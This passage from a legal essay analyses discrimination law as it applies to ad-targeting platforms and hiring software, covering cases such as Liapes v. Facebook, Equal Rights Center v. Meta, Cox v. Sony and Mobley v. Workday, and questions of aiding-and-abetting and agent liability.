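Facebook's purpose was presumably to make money by showing people ads they would respond to. Liapes first alleged that the algorithm was meant to help advertisers reach their goals, and later that it was meant to raise Facebook's revenue. The trial judge found the two complaints inconsistent and disregarded her allegations about the algorithm. The Court of Appeal saw no conflict, because Facebook made its money by helping advertisers reach people who would click.

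The judges accepted that a business may have legitimate reasons to limit whom it serves. But Liapes could not become a man in his thirties, whereas she could have complied with a rule about shirt colors. Facebook also did not argue that any public policy supported its ad tools. A company that made that argument might have a stronger defense, at least for age. In *Javorsky v. Western Athletic Clubs* (2015), another California appeals court upheld a health club's discount for people aged 18 to 29, partly because people that age tend to have less money.

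### Objections to the California ruling

Facebook asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision, and several groups wrote in support, but the court declined. Facebook's potential liability was large because the Unruh Act sets minimum damages of $4,000 for each violation, and Liapes wanted to represent a class of users.

Facebook argued that advertisers often run several versions of an ad. An insurer might show one version to men in their thirties and another, with different pictures, to women in their fifties, so a woman who misses the first loses little or nothing. If Facebook could prove that the insurers Liapes named had run such parallel ads, her claim that she missed an opportunity would look much weaker. But Liapes alleged that these campaigns had no parallel ads, and the judges had to accept that at this stage.

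In his blog post *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, the law professor Eric Goldman called the conclusion "shocking". He pointed out that life insurers routinely set prices by age and gender. If an insurer may charge a 48-year-old woman and a 35-year-old man different prices, it seems strange that it may not choose which of them to advertise to. He suggested that insurers have ordinary business reasons to prefer some customers, such as how likely they are to renew.

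The judges should have addressed insurance pricing, but they didn't. Still, a person offered a different price can compare it with other offers and accept or refuse it, while someone who never sees the ad can't. Goldman's point is also weaker for the auto insurance ads that Liapes said she missed, because in 2019 California's insurance commissioner barred auto insurers from setting rates by gender. *Manhart* does not settle the matter either way, because the justices ruled on an employer's own pension plan and said they did not mean to "revolutionize the insurance and pension industries".

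Goldman also objected to the phrase "ad denial", which he read as implying that consumers have a right to receive ads. Nobody has a right to any particular ad, just as nobody has a right to be served soup, but a restaurant that serves soup may not serve it only to men. The question is whether showing people ads is a service to Facebook's users as well as to advertisers. The Court of Appeal said that it is and that Facebook had admitted this, though many users would find that a strange way to describe ads.

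The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a policy research group, argued that with millions of ads and billions of users, the audiences of some ads will correlate with sex or age by accident. The judges had said that such correlations may be evidence of intent, which would be a serious problem if a correlation were enough to win. But they relied on the alleged skew only in combination with the allegation that Facebook expressly used age and gender. A company whose algorithm ignored both would have a much stronger defense, although it might have to go through expensive litigation before presenting it.

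ICLE also argued that it is advertisers who choose to discriminate, and that nobody would blame a hammer manufacturer for an assault. It said Facebook cannot know the motives behind millions of campaigns, so its duty should be limited to removing a discriminatory ad after someone reports it. But the people harmed never see the ad, so they are unlikely to report it. Liapes learned only from others that she had missed ads. The hammer comparison fits the menu of targeting options better than the algorithm, because the algorithm itself picks who sees an ad.

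The most convincing objection concerns ads for things other than insurance. Szabo (2023), writing for NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, gave examples of targeted ads that most people would want to allow: ads for a Muslim women's prayer group looking for members, a small shop selling saris, and a nonprofit that promotes gay men's health. The judges did not explain why these would be lawful. Their reasoning about who classifies users does not depend on the product being insurance, which is why Goldman thought they had put the whole ad industry at risk.

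A court could limit the ruling by finding that public policy supports health outreach to gay men, or that a sari ad sent only to women deprives men of nothing they wanted. The sari shop could instead target people who have looked at saris, whatever their sex. Judges would have to work out the limits on the ruling case by case, and in the meantime a cautious provider might remove useful options along with harmful ones.

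### The separate rule for publishers of housing ads

The Fair Housing Act bans discriminatory housing ads themselves, so a publisher can break the law by running one without treating anybody differently. The leading case is *Ragin v. New York Times Co.* (1991), from the federal appeals court in New York. Luther Ragin and other Black plaintiffs alleged that over twenty years the newspaper had printed thousands of housing ads with pictures of people, and that almost none of the people shown as likely residents were Black. They alleged that the Black people who did appear were often doormen or maintenance workers.

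The judges held that the *Times* broke the law if it printed an ad that would suggest to an ordinary reader, neither unusually suspicious nor unusually insensitive, that the landlord preferred a certain race. This applied even though the *Times* had not written the ads, and the plaintiffs did not have to prove that it wanted to keep Black people out of any building. The *Times* argued that checking ads for racial messages would be too great a burden, but the judges replied that it already checked its ads for many other things. Like the California ruling, this decision only let the case proceed.

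This rule is stricter on the provider than disparate treatment law because it does not require a motive, even though someone else created the ad. But it is awkward to apply to Facebook. If a landlord shows an apartment ad with unobjectionable content only to people without children, an ordinary reader who sees it will learn nothing about her preference, and the people who could complain will not see it. In its 1989 advertising regulations, HUD tried to close part of this gap by covering landlords who choose where to advertise in order to keep information from a protected group. That describes the landlord's choice of audience fairly well, but it is less clear that the platform "publishes" her choice. Section 230 also protects many websites from liability for the content of ads that others write, a protection that printed newspapers do not have.

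### The ruling on college ads in Washington, D.C.

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organization in Washington, sued Meta in the city's Superior Court in February 2025. Its complaint (Equal Rights Center, 2025) alleges that Meta's delivery algorithm shows ads for for-profit colleges disproportionately to Black users and ads for public colleges disproportionately to white users. The complaint concerns only ad delivery, which Meta controls alone, so Meta cannot say that it was following an advertiser's selections. Meta says that it shows people the ads most relevant to them.

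Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss the case in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (July 24, 2025). The center had sued under the city's consumer protection law, which allows a plaintiff to rely on a violation of another statute, here the D.C. Human Rights Act. That Act forbids denying anyone the "full and equal enjoyment" of a business's services wholly or partly for a discriminatory reason. The center alleged that Facebook and Instagram are businesses open to the public, that personalized ads are one of their services, and that Meta gives Black users a worse version of that service because of their race. Williams called this "an archetypal allegation" of a violation of the Act.

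Meta argued that the claim belonged under another part of the Act, which bans publishing an ad that indicates that a business will refuse people service. The center would have lost there because no college said in its ad that Black students were unwelcome. The *Ragin* rule is hard to apply to targeting for the same reason. Williams held that this ban did not apply, since the center was complaining about the steering and not about the content of the ads.

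Meta also argued that the center had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams addressed this argument under a heading about disparate impact and applied that test. She found that the center had identified a specific practice (the algorithm) and connected it to a specific disparity (which ads Black users see). She did not discuss what would prove intent, or whether using race as one input among many would be enough. She also did not examine whether Meta had a justification for the disparity.

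Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, nevertheless reads the order as endorsing both theories. He used to lead the legal team that developed the case, so he knows it well but is not a neutral reader. His view has some support. A claim under the equal-enjoyment provision requires a "discriminatory reason", and Williams held that the center had alleged every element of such a claim. She also accepted at face value its allegation that Meta steers ads based on users' actual or perceived race. But the order explains little about when an algorithm discriminates intentionally, and because it comes from a trial judge, it does not bind other courts.

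Brody makes a better case for the theory itself. He notes that the Supreme Court rejected a similar appeal to averages in *Henderson v. United States* (1950), where a railroad reserved fewer dining-car tables for Black passengers because fewer of them ate there. The Court said the railroad could not justify refusing a passenger a seat by showing that, on average, people like him are served. A Black student who would have liked to see an ad for a public university could make the same objection if a platform didn't show it to her because it estimated that people like her prefer other ads.

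The center's other claim does not require proof of discriminatory intent or unequal effects. It alleges that Meta misled users by saying it shows them the most relevant ads, without disclosing that race affects the choice. Under the consumer protection provisions involved, the center does not have to show that Meta meant to mislead anyone or that any user was misled. Williams let this claim proceed as well. Brody traces it to 1968, when the Federal Trade Commission found that landlords had deceived the public by advertising apartments without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. A company can answer such a claim by disclosing what its algorithm does, but that would not help it against a claim of discrimination.

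### The federal retreat from disparate impact

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025, three months before the D.C. ruling. The order declared a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority and the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose such liability. The retreats at HUD, the CFPB and the EEOC in 2026 followed from the same policy.

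In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded, without first asking for public comment, the parts of its regulations that had barred its grant recipients from using neutral practices with unjustified unequal effects by race or national origin. The direct effect on ad platforms was small because the regulations applied to organizations that take federal money, and the Supreme Court had held in 2001 that private people could not sue to enforce them. But the rescission left one fewer area in which the federal government would challenge a rule for its effects alone.

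This makes it more important whether a provider's conduct counts as disparate treatment. The Justice Department's 2022 lawsuit against Meta alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. According to the department's announcement, reprinted by SM Corridor News, Meta's machine-learning algorithms used protected traits "in part" to choose who would see a housing ad. The government could still bring that claim today without relying on disparate impact. It would be much less likely to sue over an algorithm that had never been given anyone's race or sex, however unequal the results. Private plaintiffs and state officials could still challenge such an algorithm under the statutes that allow it.

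Providers therefore have a strong reason to delete protected traits from their systems and a weaker reason to check what happens afterward. They may even worry that checking for disparities and correcting them could expose them to claims. Meta's settlement requires it to estimate the race or ethnicity of people who see housing ads and to adjust delivery when the gap is too large. A white user who missed an ad because of such an adjustment could argue that Meta had treated him differently because of his race, and after *Ames* he would face the same standard as any other plaintiff. The judge who approved the settlement did not have to decide whether that argument was correct.

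## When is the provider liable for helping a user discriminate?

A provider that has not discriminated can still be liable for helping a user who has, which lawyers call aiding and abetting. It is the main kind of secondary liability, meaning liability for another person's wrong, and the victim can usually collect the same damages from the helper as from the wrongdoer. The rules come mostly from common law, which judges develop case by case, though some anti-discrimination statutes also ban helping someone discriminate.

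In California, a plaintiff ordinarily has to prove three things:

1. The user wronged her.
2. The helper knew that the user was doing so.
3. The helper gave the user substantial assistance or encouragement.

California courts also recognize a variant for someone who substantially assists a wrong and whose own conduct, considered separately, breached a duty to the victim. That variant would fit Liapes's case, because she accused Facebook of discriminating itself as well as helping others discriminate, but the court applied the ordinary three elements.

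### The three elements in the Liapes case

Helping someone do something lawful is not aiding and abetting, so a claim can fail on the first element alone. If a landlord uses software to keep 25-year-olds out of an apartment, the software company has not helped her break the federal Fair Housing Act, which does not cover age.

Liapes was allowed to sue Facebook without suing the insurers, but she still had to show that the insurers had broken the law. The California Court of Appeal held that their targeting by age and gender violated the Unruh Act "as explained above". However, its earlier explanation was mainly about Facebook's conduct. The court did not ask separately whether an insurer that advertises only to men aged 30 to 49 has denied women a service. Facebook could still try to show that the insurers had not done so, for instance by proving that they ran parallel ads for women. If it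 succeeded, it could not be liable for helping them discriminate.

The plaintiff also has to identify correctly who helped whom. In *Shah v. Woodbury University* (October 2025), a Facebook user sued the university, an advertiser, claiming it had helped Facebook discriminate. *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the appeals court, which found this claim inconsistent with the complaint's repeated allegation that Facebook's delivery algorithm discriminated whatever audience an advertiser selected. In targeting, the roles are reversed, because the insurer makes the discriminatory choice and Facebook carries it out.

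California courts require the provider to have actual knowledge of the specific wrong, and a suspicion that some customers misbehave is not enough. Liapes alleged that Facebook knew which advertisers were insurers because its code labels each advertiser by type of business. It allegedly also knew what each ad was about, and knew the age and gender limits because it approved and sent out every ad. These allegations were specific because an advertiser's choice of audience is a recorded setting. Other kinds of wrongdoing are harder to see. Tushnet (2026) describes a case about fraudulent ads in which the plaintiffs relied partly on repeated earlier lawsuits against Meta over similar schemes, and Meta replied that it did not know what the scammers were doing.

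In California, the helper must know that the other person's conduct "constitutes a breach of duty". The law on excluding women from insurance ads was unsettled when Liapes sued in 2020, so Facebook may have known that an insurer was excluding women without knowing that this was illegal. The judges treated knowledge of the exclusion as enough and did not address the harder question of whether Facebook also had to know it was illegal. A provider that still offers these settings to insurers in California will find it much harder to plead ignorance, now that a court has said what the law is in a published decision.

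For substantial assistance, the judges relied on four things:

- Facebook followed the insurers' selections each time it sent an ad.
- It could have rejected those ads and didn't.
- It kept the age and gender settings although it knew that advertisers were using them to discriminate.
- It encouraged advertisers to narrow their audiences by gender.

The first and last of these are Facebook's own acts. The other two are failures to stop someone else, and the main dispute in the Supreme Court's recent cases on helping has been whether such failures count as help.

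Facebook also argued that Liapes had to allege that it specifically intended to help the insurers discriminate, beyond knowing that they were doing it. California courts have disagreed about whether this is required. The judges did not settle the question, because Liapes had alleged that Facebook "encourages, facilitates, expects, and wants" advertisers to routinely exclude women and older people, which was enough to suggest intent at the start of a lawsuit. At trial she would need evidence, and Facebook would presumably reply that it wanted advertisers to buy effective ads and did not care whom they excluded.

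### Video recorders and file sharing

If knowledge and some assistance were always enough, almost any business could be liable for what its customers do. For example, a locksmith who teaches classes knows that some of his students will become burglars. The Supreme Court has dealt with this problem in five important cases about ordinary products and services, none of which was about discrimination.

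The first two concerned copyright. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), two film studios sued the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because customers used it to copy television programs without permission. The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law under which a company is not liable merely for selling equipment with substantial lawful uses, even if it knows that some buyers will use it to infringe. Recording a program to watch later was such a use. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) recounts that the major sports leagues testified that they did not object to people recording their games, and that the children's television host Fred Rogers was glad that parents could record his show.

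Grokster and StreamCast distributed software that let people copy files directly from one another's computers, and most of what they copied was pirated. The lower courts ruled for the companies because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court reversed in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005), holding that a company that distributes a product with the object of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the product has lawful uses. This is called inducement, and the justices found three pieces of evidence for it. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had closed after losing in court. Neither had tried to develop a filter for pirated files. Both made their money from advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more. The justices added that the lack of a filter would not have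 been enough by itself.

### Terrorists and gun dealers

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms and had not done enough to stop it. A federal statute allows victims of terrorism to sue anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The Supreme Court used the common law to interpret those words.

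Congress had pointed to *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) as the model. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, who came home most evenings with antiques and jewelry and melted some of the metal down in their garage. She kept the books, handled customers' payments and falsified her tax returns. Welch killed a man who surprised him during a burglary. Hamilton was not there and did not know about the killing, but the court held her liable for it because violence is a foreseeable result of burglary and she had knowingly helped Welch profit from his burglaries.

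In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh*, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The social media companies had let ISIS post on the same terms as everyone else, mostly without reviewing the posts. Their recommendation algorithms matched ISIS videos with likely viewers, just as they did with cooking videos. The plaintiffs were essentially complaining that the companies had failed to stop ISIS from using their platforms, and the Court wrote that courts have long been wary of holding people liable for failing to act.

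The justices also explained that knowledge and assistance work on a sliding scale. A court can infer guilty participation fairly easily from direct and extraordinary help, but if the help is remote or routine, the plaintiff needs stronger evidence that the helper meant the wrong to succeed. Against Google alone, the plaintiffs alleged that it had reviewed and approved some ISIS videos and shared advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The justices rejected this claim too, because the plaintiffs had not said how many videos were involved or how much money Google had shared, which could have been as little as $50.

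Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (June 2025), the Court applied the same principles to the gun industry. Mexico alleged that seven American manufacturers had helped dealers sell guns illegally to people who supplied drug cartels. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of their products, but not if they knowingly violate gun laws, which can include helping a dealer violate them. The justices unanimously ruled against Mexico.

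The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's contrast between the gun makers and Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy. In 1943 the Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction for its part in a small-town doctor's illegal morphine business. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Direct Sales sold this one 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine, and used discounts and high-pressure sales methods to sell him more. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. Mexico did not allege that the gun makers had done anything comparable for rogue dealers. The gun makers sold to everyone on the same terms, through independent distributors, and Mexico had not named the dealers who were breaking the law.

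Mexico also argued that manufacturers designed some guns, such as a pistol engraved with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata, to appeal to the cartels. Kagan answered that such guns may also appeal to "millions of law-abiding Hispanic Americans" (opinion reproduced in FindLaw, 2025). A design that lawful customers want is therefore poor evidence that the manufacturer is helping the unlawful ones. Facebook could make a similar argument about its gender setting, which lawful advertisers such as bridal shops also use.

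### *Cox v. Sony*

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for Sony and other music companies sent it 163,148 notices that particular connections were being used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but in that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony sued Cox for continuing to serve people it knew to be infringers, and a jury awarded $1 billion.

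In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox, although only seven justices joined the main opinion. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in that opinion that a provider is liable for a user's copyright infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, as in *Grokster*, or that it tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and internet service has many lawful uses, so Cox was not liable even though it knew some subscribers were infringing and kept them connected.

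Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had ruled out aiding-and-abetting liability for no good reason. In her view, *Grokster* had deliberately left room for other common-law rules. She also argued that, under the common law, a person intends a result if he acts knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could therefore be liable even if he would prefer that nobody got shot.

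Cox won under this test too, because the many notices it received identified connections, not the people using them. The infringer might have been a teenager in the house, a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password, or one of the thousands of customers of a smaller internet company that bought its access from Cox. But the two approaches lead to different results when the provider knows more. Sotomayor imagined a man who tells a store he needs a new connection because another company cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the store can sell him one without risking liability.

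Ochoa, a law professor, similarly argues that the majority applied a rule about products to services without addressing a difference between them. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, so it could not learn which buyers would infringe. A company that provides a continuing service can find out which customers infringe, and the question is then whether it must stop serving them.

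### Can both rulings stand?

Formally, there is no conflict, because *Cox* interprets the federal Copyright Act and Liapes's claim arises under California law, on which California's courts have the last word. *Taamneh* does not bind them here either, since it interprets a federal terrorism statute. Jackson wrote separately in that case to warn that its common-law principles "do not necessarily translate to other contexts". The Supreme Court does not apply a single rule across federal law either. In 1982, it held that a manufacturer is liable for trademark infringement if it keeps supplying someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing, which is close to the rule it rejected for copyright in *Cox*. Ochoa expects defendants to use *Cox* to attack the trademark rule.

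Still, the underlying question in both cases is whether a provider becomes responsible for a user's wrong by knowing about it and carrying on as before. California took its rule from the same common law that the Supreme Court interpreted in *Taamneh*, which was decided four months before *Liapes*. On his blog, Eric Goldman called the *Liapes* court's failure to mention *Taamneh* "glaring and confidence-rattling". ICLE (2023) described the *Liapes* ruling as "a boundless theory of liability".

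Facebook's best argument under *Taamneh* is that it offered the age and gender settings to every advertiser, including insurers, on the same terms, just as the gun makers sold to every distributor. On that view, the judges should have given no weight to the fact that Facebook kept the settings while knowing how insurers used them, because that is a failure to stop the insurers. The judges' reliance on Facebook's power to reject ads is weak for the same reason; every platform in *Taamneh* could have deleted ISIS accounts.

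But if Liapes's allegations are true, Facebook did much more than the platforms in *Taamneh*. Its employees told advertisers, in training material, when to exclude a gender, and the Supreme Court lists encouragement and advice among the classic forms of aiding. Facebook also allegedly approved each ad, knowing who the advertiser was, what it was selling and which people it had excluded, and then withheld the ad from those people. The algorithms in *Taamneh* matched any content with anyone likely to watch it, whereas Facebook's targeting tool sorted people by sex at the advertiser's request. Liapes also identified particular ads, while Mexico could not identify particular gun sales. Her broader claim about thousands of other insurance ads is more vulnerable, because the Court requires a plaintiff who accuses a company of helping with a whole category of wrongs to show "pervasive, systemic,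 and culpable" help.

In *Taamneh*, the justices gave an example that favors Liapes. Among the situations in which a platform might be liable, they cited *The Passaic Daily News v. Blair* (1973), a New Jersey case about a newspaper that printed discriminatory job ads. The newspaper sorted its help-wanted ads into columns headed "male", "female" and "male-female". Employers chose the column, but the newspaper had written the headings. A gender menu in an ad tool sorts ads in much the same way, and it excludes people more thoroughly because it can keep women from seeing an ad at all, while they could still read the newspaper's men's column.

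Facebook would do worse under Sotomayor's test than Cox did. Cox avoided liability under that test because it could not tell who was infringing, but Facebook knew which insurer had excluded which people. Facebook could also be certain of the result because it produced that result itself. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, Liapes would have to rely on inducement, since Facebook's settings have plenty of lawful uses. She would have some evidence, such as the tip for bridal shops, but that tip does not obviously urge insurers to break the law. An email in which a sales representative advised an insurer to leave women out would be stronger evidence.

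The complaint in *Liapes* would therefore probably survive even if California adopted the reasoning in *Taamneh*, though on narrower grounds than the Court of Appeal gave. If California adopted the rule in *Cox*, the outcome would depend on what Facebook had told insurers. In either case, the courts would have to answer the question about specific intent that the Court of Appeal left open.

There is also a practical reason to treat the two situations differently, though the majority in *Cox* did not rely on it. Cox could stop an infringer only by disconnecting a household, a dormitory or a hospital from the internet, whereas Facebook could reject one ad, or remove two settings from the form that insurers fill in, without changing anything else.

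### A gender setting and a blank box

Suppose a company makes software for advertising all kinds of things, with a switch that limits an ad to men or women. Its staff know that landlords sometimes use the switch, because the company records every selection. Under the reasoning in *Liapes*, the company would probably be liable because it knows about the landlords, carries out their choice each time, and has kept the switch. Under the rule in *Cox*, it would not be liable as long as it never encouraged landlords to use the switch, because clothing shops and barbers use it lawfully.

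If the switch appears only on the form for apartment ads, the *Cox* rule becomes harder to apply. A switch that hid apartments from Black users would have no significant lawful use, so it looks tailored to discrimination. But hiding them from families with children would have a lawful use, because federal law lets housing communities for people aged 55 and over exclude children. A judge would have to decide whether that use is substantial, and whether to examine the switch alone or the whole program, which has many lawful features. The justices did not face this problem in *Cox*, because internet access has no separate part that is useful only for piracy. The federal appeals court for patent cases did in *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008). It held that a company that sells a component useful only for infringement cannot escape liability by bundling it with other components. Since the majority in *Cox*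 modeled its rule on patent law, *Ricoh* is a natural precedent to follow.

A blank text box is much safer for the provider. When a landlord types "no children" into the description of her apartment, the software prints her words as it would print any others. The justices warned in *Taamneh* that a careless rule would make companies that carry mail or email liable for the messages. Without some notice of what the landlord wrote, the company lacks the knowledge that both California law and Sotomayor's test require. (The federal ban on publishing discriminatory housing ads is a separate matter, since it does not depend on aiding and abetting.)

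Suppose a fair housing group writes to the company twenty times about this landlord, enclosing her ads, and the company does nothing. In a copyright case, the company would win under *Cox*, though Sotomayor might well hold it liable because the letters identify the wrongdoer. Under California law, the company now knows about the discrimination, but it is unclear whether ordinary service to a known wrongdoer amounts to substantial assistance. In *Liapes*, the judges counted it against Facebook that it had kept its settings, but those settings made it easy to exclude women. The argument is weaker for a blank box, which does nothing to aid discrimination in particular.

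The comparison changes if the software acts on what people type. Suppose the landlord writes "don't show this to parents", and the program works out which users are parents and hides the ad from them. This helps her as much as a menu would, but the company may know less about it, because people can phrase such a request in countless ways and nobody may be tracking them. A rule that depends on knowledge therefore gives companies a reason to replace menus with text boxes and not to look at what people enter. Ochoa describes a partial answer from patent law. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it, but not if it merely fails to check.

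### Statutes that forbid helping

Some states do not leave the question to the common law. Under New Jersey's Law Against Discrimination, which the New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 179* sets out, nobody may "aid, abet, incite, compel or coerce" a violation, and it makes no difference whether the helper is an employer. Several other laws have similar clauses:

- California's employment statute, the Fair Employment and Housing Act, forbids any person to aid or abet a violation.
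- The Unruh Act makes anyone who "aids or incites" a denial of equal service liable for damages. The judges in *Liapes* did not rely on these words and used the common-law test.
- New York's Human Rights Law, Massachusetts's employment discrimination statute and the D.C. Human Rights Act all forbid any person to aid or abet what they prohibit.

These clauses make *Cox* less relevant, because Thomas relied on the fact that the Copyright Act does not mention helpers. They are also useful against software companies, which are often not the employer or landlord that the rest of a statute covers. In *Griffin v. Sirva* (2017), a moving company fired two workers because of their criminal records, after a larger company's contract required background checks for anyone on its jobs. New York's highest court held that the state's clause can reach a company that does not employ the worker and is based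 in another state.

A plaintiff suing under a clause like this must still prove the usual elements. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 2004 that the state's clause requires knowing and substantial assistance, as the common law does. In a 2021 California case summarized in Midpage's *Smith v. BP Lubricants USA*, a Jiffy Lube employee sued BP and one of its staff for aiding racial harassment by Jiffy Lube. BP objected that it was not his employer and that he had not alleged that it knew of any violation or substantially assisted one. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of that claim but let him sue BP under the Unruh Act for discriminating against him directly. A plaintiff whose aiding claim fails may therefore still have a claim for direct discrimination.

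Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, but has no clause on people who help them discriminate. In *Cox* the justices repeated a principle from a 1994 securities case, *Central Bank of Denver*, that when Congress wants to make helpers liable, it ordinarily says so expressly. A court that applied this principle to Title VII would have little basis for adding a general rule against aiding. The missing clause made a difference for newspapers that ran sex-segregated job columns. In 1970 a federal judge in California held that Title VII did not apply to one such newspaper because it was not an "employment agency". Three years later the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld a state rule that banned the same kind of columns. Someone who wants to sue a software company under Title VII therefore has to argue that it is an employer, employment agency or union, or that it acted as the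 employer's agent.

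## When does the law treat a software vendor as its customer's agent?

Title VII covers an employer's agents, though it has no clause on people who help an employer discriminate. It defines "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer, as do the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA). An agent is, roughly, someone who acts for another person and under that person's control, as a lawyer does for a client. If a company that makes hiring software is its customers' agent, these statutes treat it as an employer, and a rejected applicant can sue it directly.

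The test case is *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, which began in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Employers use Workday's software to manage staff and hire. Judge Rita Lin has let the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent go forward, but no appeals court has reviewed her rulings, and nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates.

### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. He submitted his resume through Workday pages on the employers' websites. The resume showed that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college,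 so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Some employers also required a personality test, on which he said people with depression tend to do worse. He alleged that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that matched the contract work he was already doing there, and that Unum rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

Mobley sued only Workday and none of the employers. Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. He had called Workday an employment agency without alleging whether its tools screened people by the employers' criteria, by Workday's own algorithms, or by both, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc's Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024). Lin said he could also argue that Workday was an agent. On July 12, 2024, she ruled on his new complaint, taking his factual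 allegations as true:

| Claim or theory | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday is an employment agency | Dismissed | Agencies find candidates for employers, and Mobley found the jobs himself |
| Workday is its customers' agent | Allowed | Employers allegedly handed it their task of rejecting applicants |
| Workday discriminated intentionally | Dismissed | Mobley alleged no facts suggesting that it wanted unequal results |
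| Its tools have a disparate impact by race, age and disability | Allowed | The many rejections, and allegations of biased training data, made this plausible |
| It aided employers' discrimination, under California law | Dismissed, with permission to try again | Mobley named no employer that had discriminated and did not allege that Workday knew of one |

Lin relied partly on *Manhart*, the pension case, for the agent theory. In that case, the Supreme Court remarked that employers cannot avoid Title VII by delegating a discriminatory program to a shell company. She also cited a 1982 decision in which the federal appeals court in New York held a pension administrator liable as an employer's agent because it used mortality tables that led to lower payments for women. She wrote that if software were exempt, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that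 did the same calculations.

Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but does not let anyone sue the agents themselves. It cited *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that employees cannot sue their supervisors personally under Title VII. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and she also rejected it on the merits. The Ninth Circuit had wanted to spare individuals with little money, and it had assumed that employers control their supervisors tightly enough that suing the employer is sufficient. Neither reason applied to a software company whose customers allegedly did not control it tightly.

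Lin had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its program screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, when the employers using it do not know. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were exempt as well, Lin reasoned, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Applicants could still sue the employers over the program's unequal effects, but it would be strange to exempt the only party that knew about the discrimination.

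### Spreadsheets, email and screening software

Lin wrote that many software vendors are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for an email provider that delivers a rejection. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, and was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". Courts look at which function the employer handed over, so it did not matter that software did this instead of a person reading resumes.

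The employer with the spreadsheet openly excludes people by age, while Mobley does not claim that Workday's tools contain any rule about age. The seriousness of the discrimination does not affect this test, which depends on whether the employer or the vendor supplied the standard that the software applied.

This makes Mobley's 1:50 a.m. rejection weaker evidence than it first appears. Lin reasonably inferred from it that no human had made the decision. But Workday explained in a March 2025 brief that customers can write their own rules, such as rejecting everyone who is unwilling to relocate, and that the software then sends the rejections automatically. A rule like that could reject someone at that hour and still be "rote" in Lin's sense. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, treats a rejection too fast for human review as a sign that the employer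 has delegated the decision to the vendor. But speed shows only that the process was automatic, and Mobley needs the employer's settings to learn whose standard the software applied.

Most hiring software falls between a spreadsheet and a program that rejects people by itself. Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares a resume with the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and a recruiter then decides. Workday says that the rating is not a recommendation and that customers may ignore it or switch the feature off. Lin held in May 2025 that software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically, and that a "low" rating could count as taking part.

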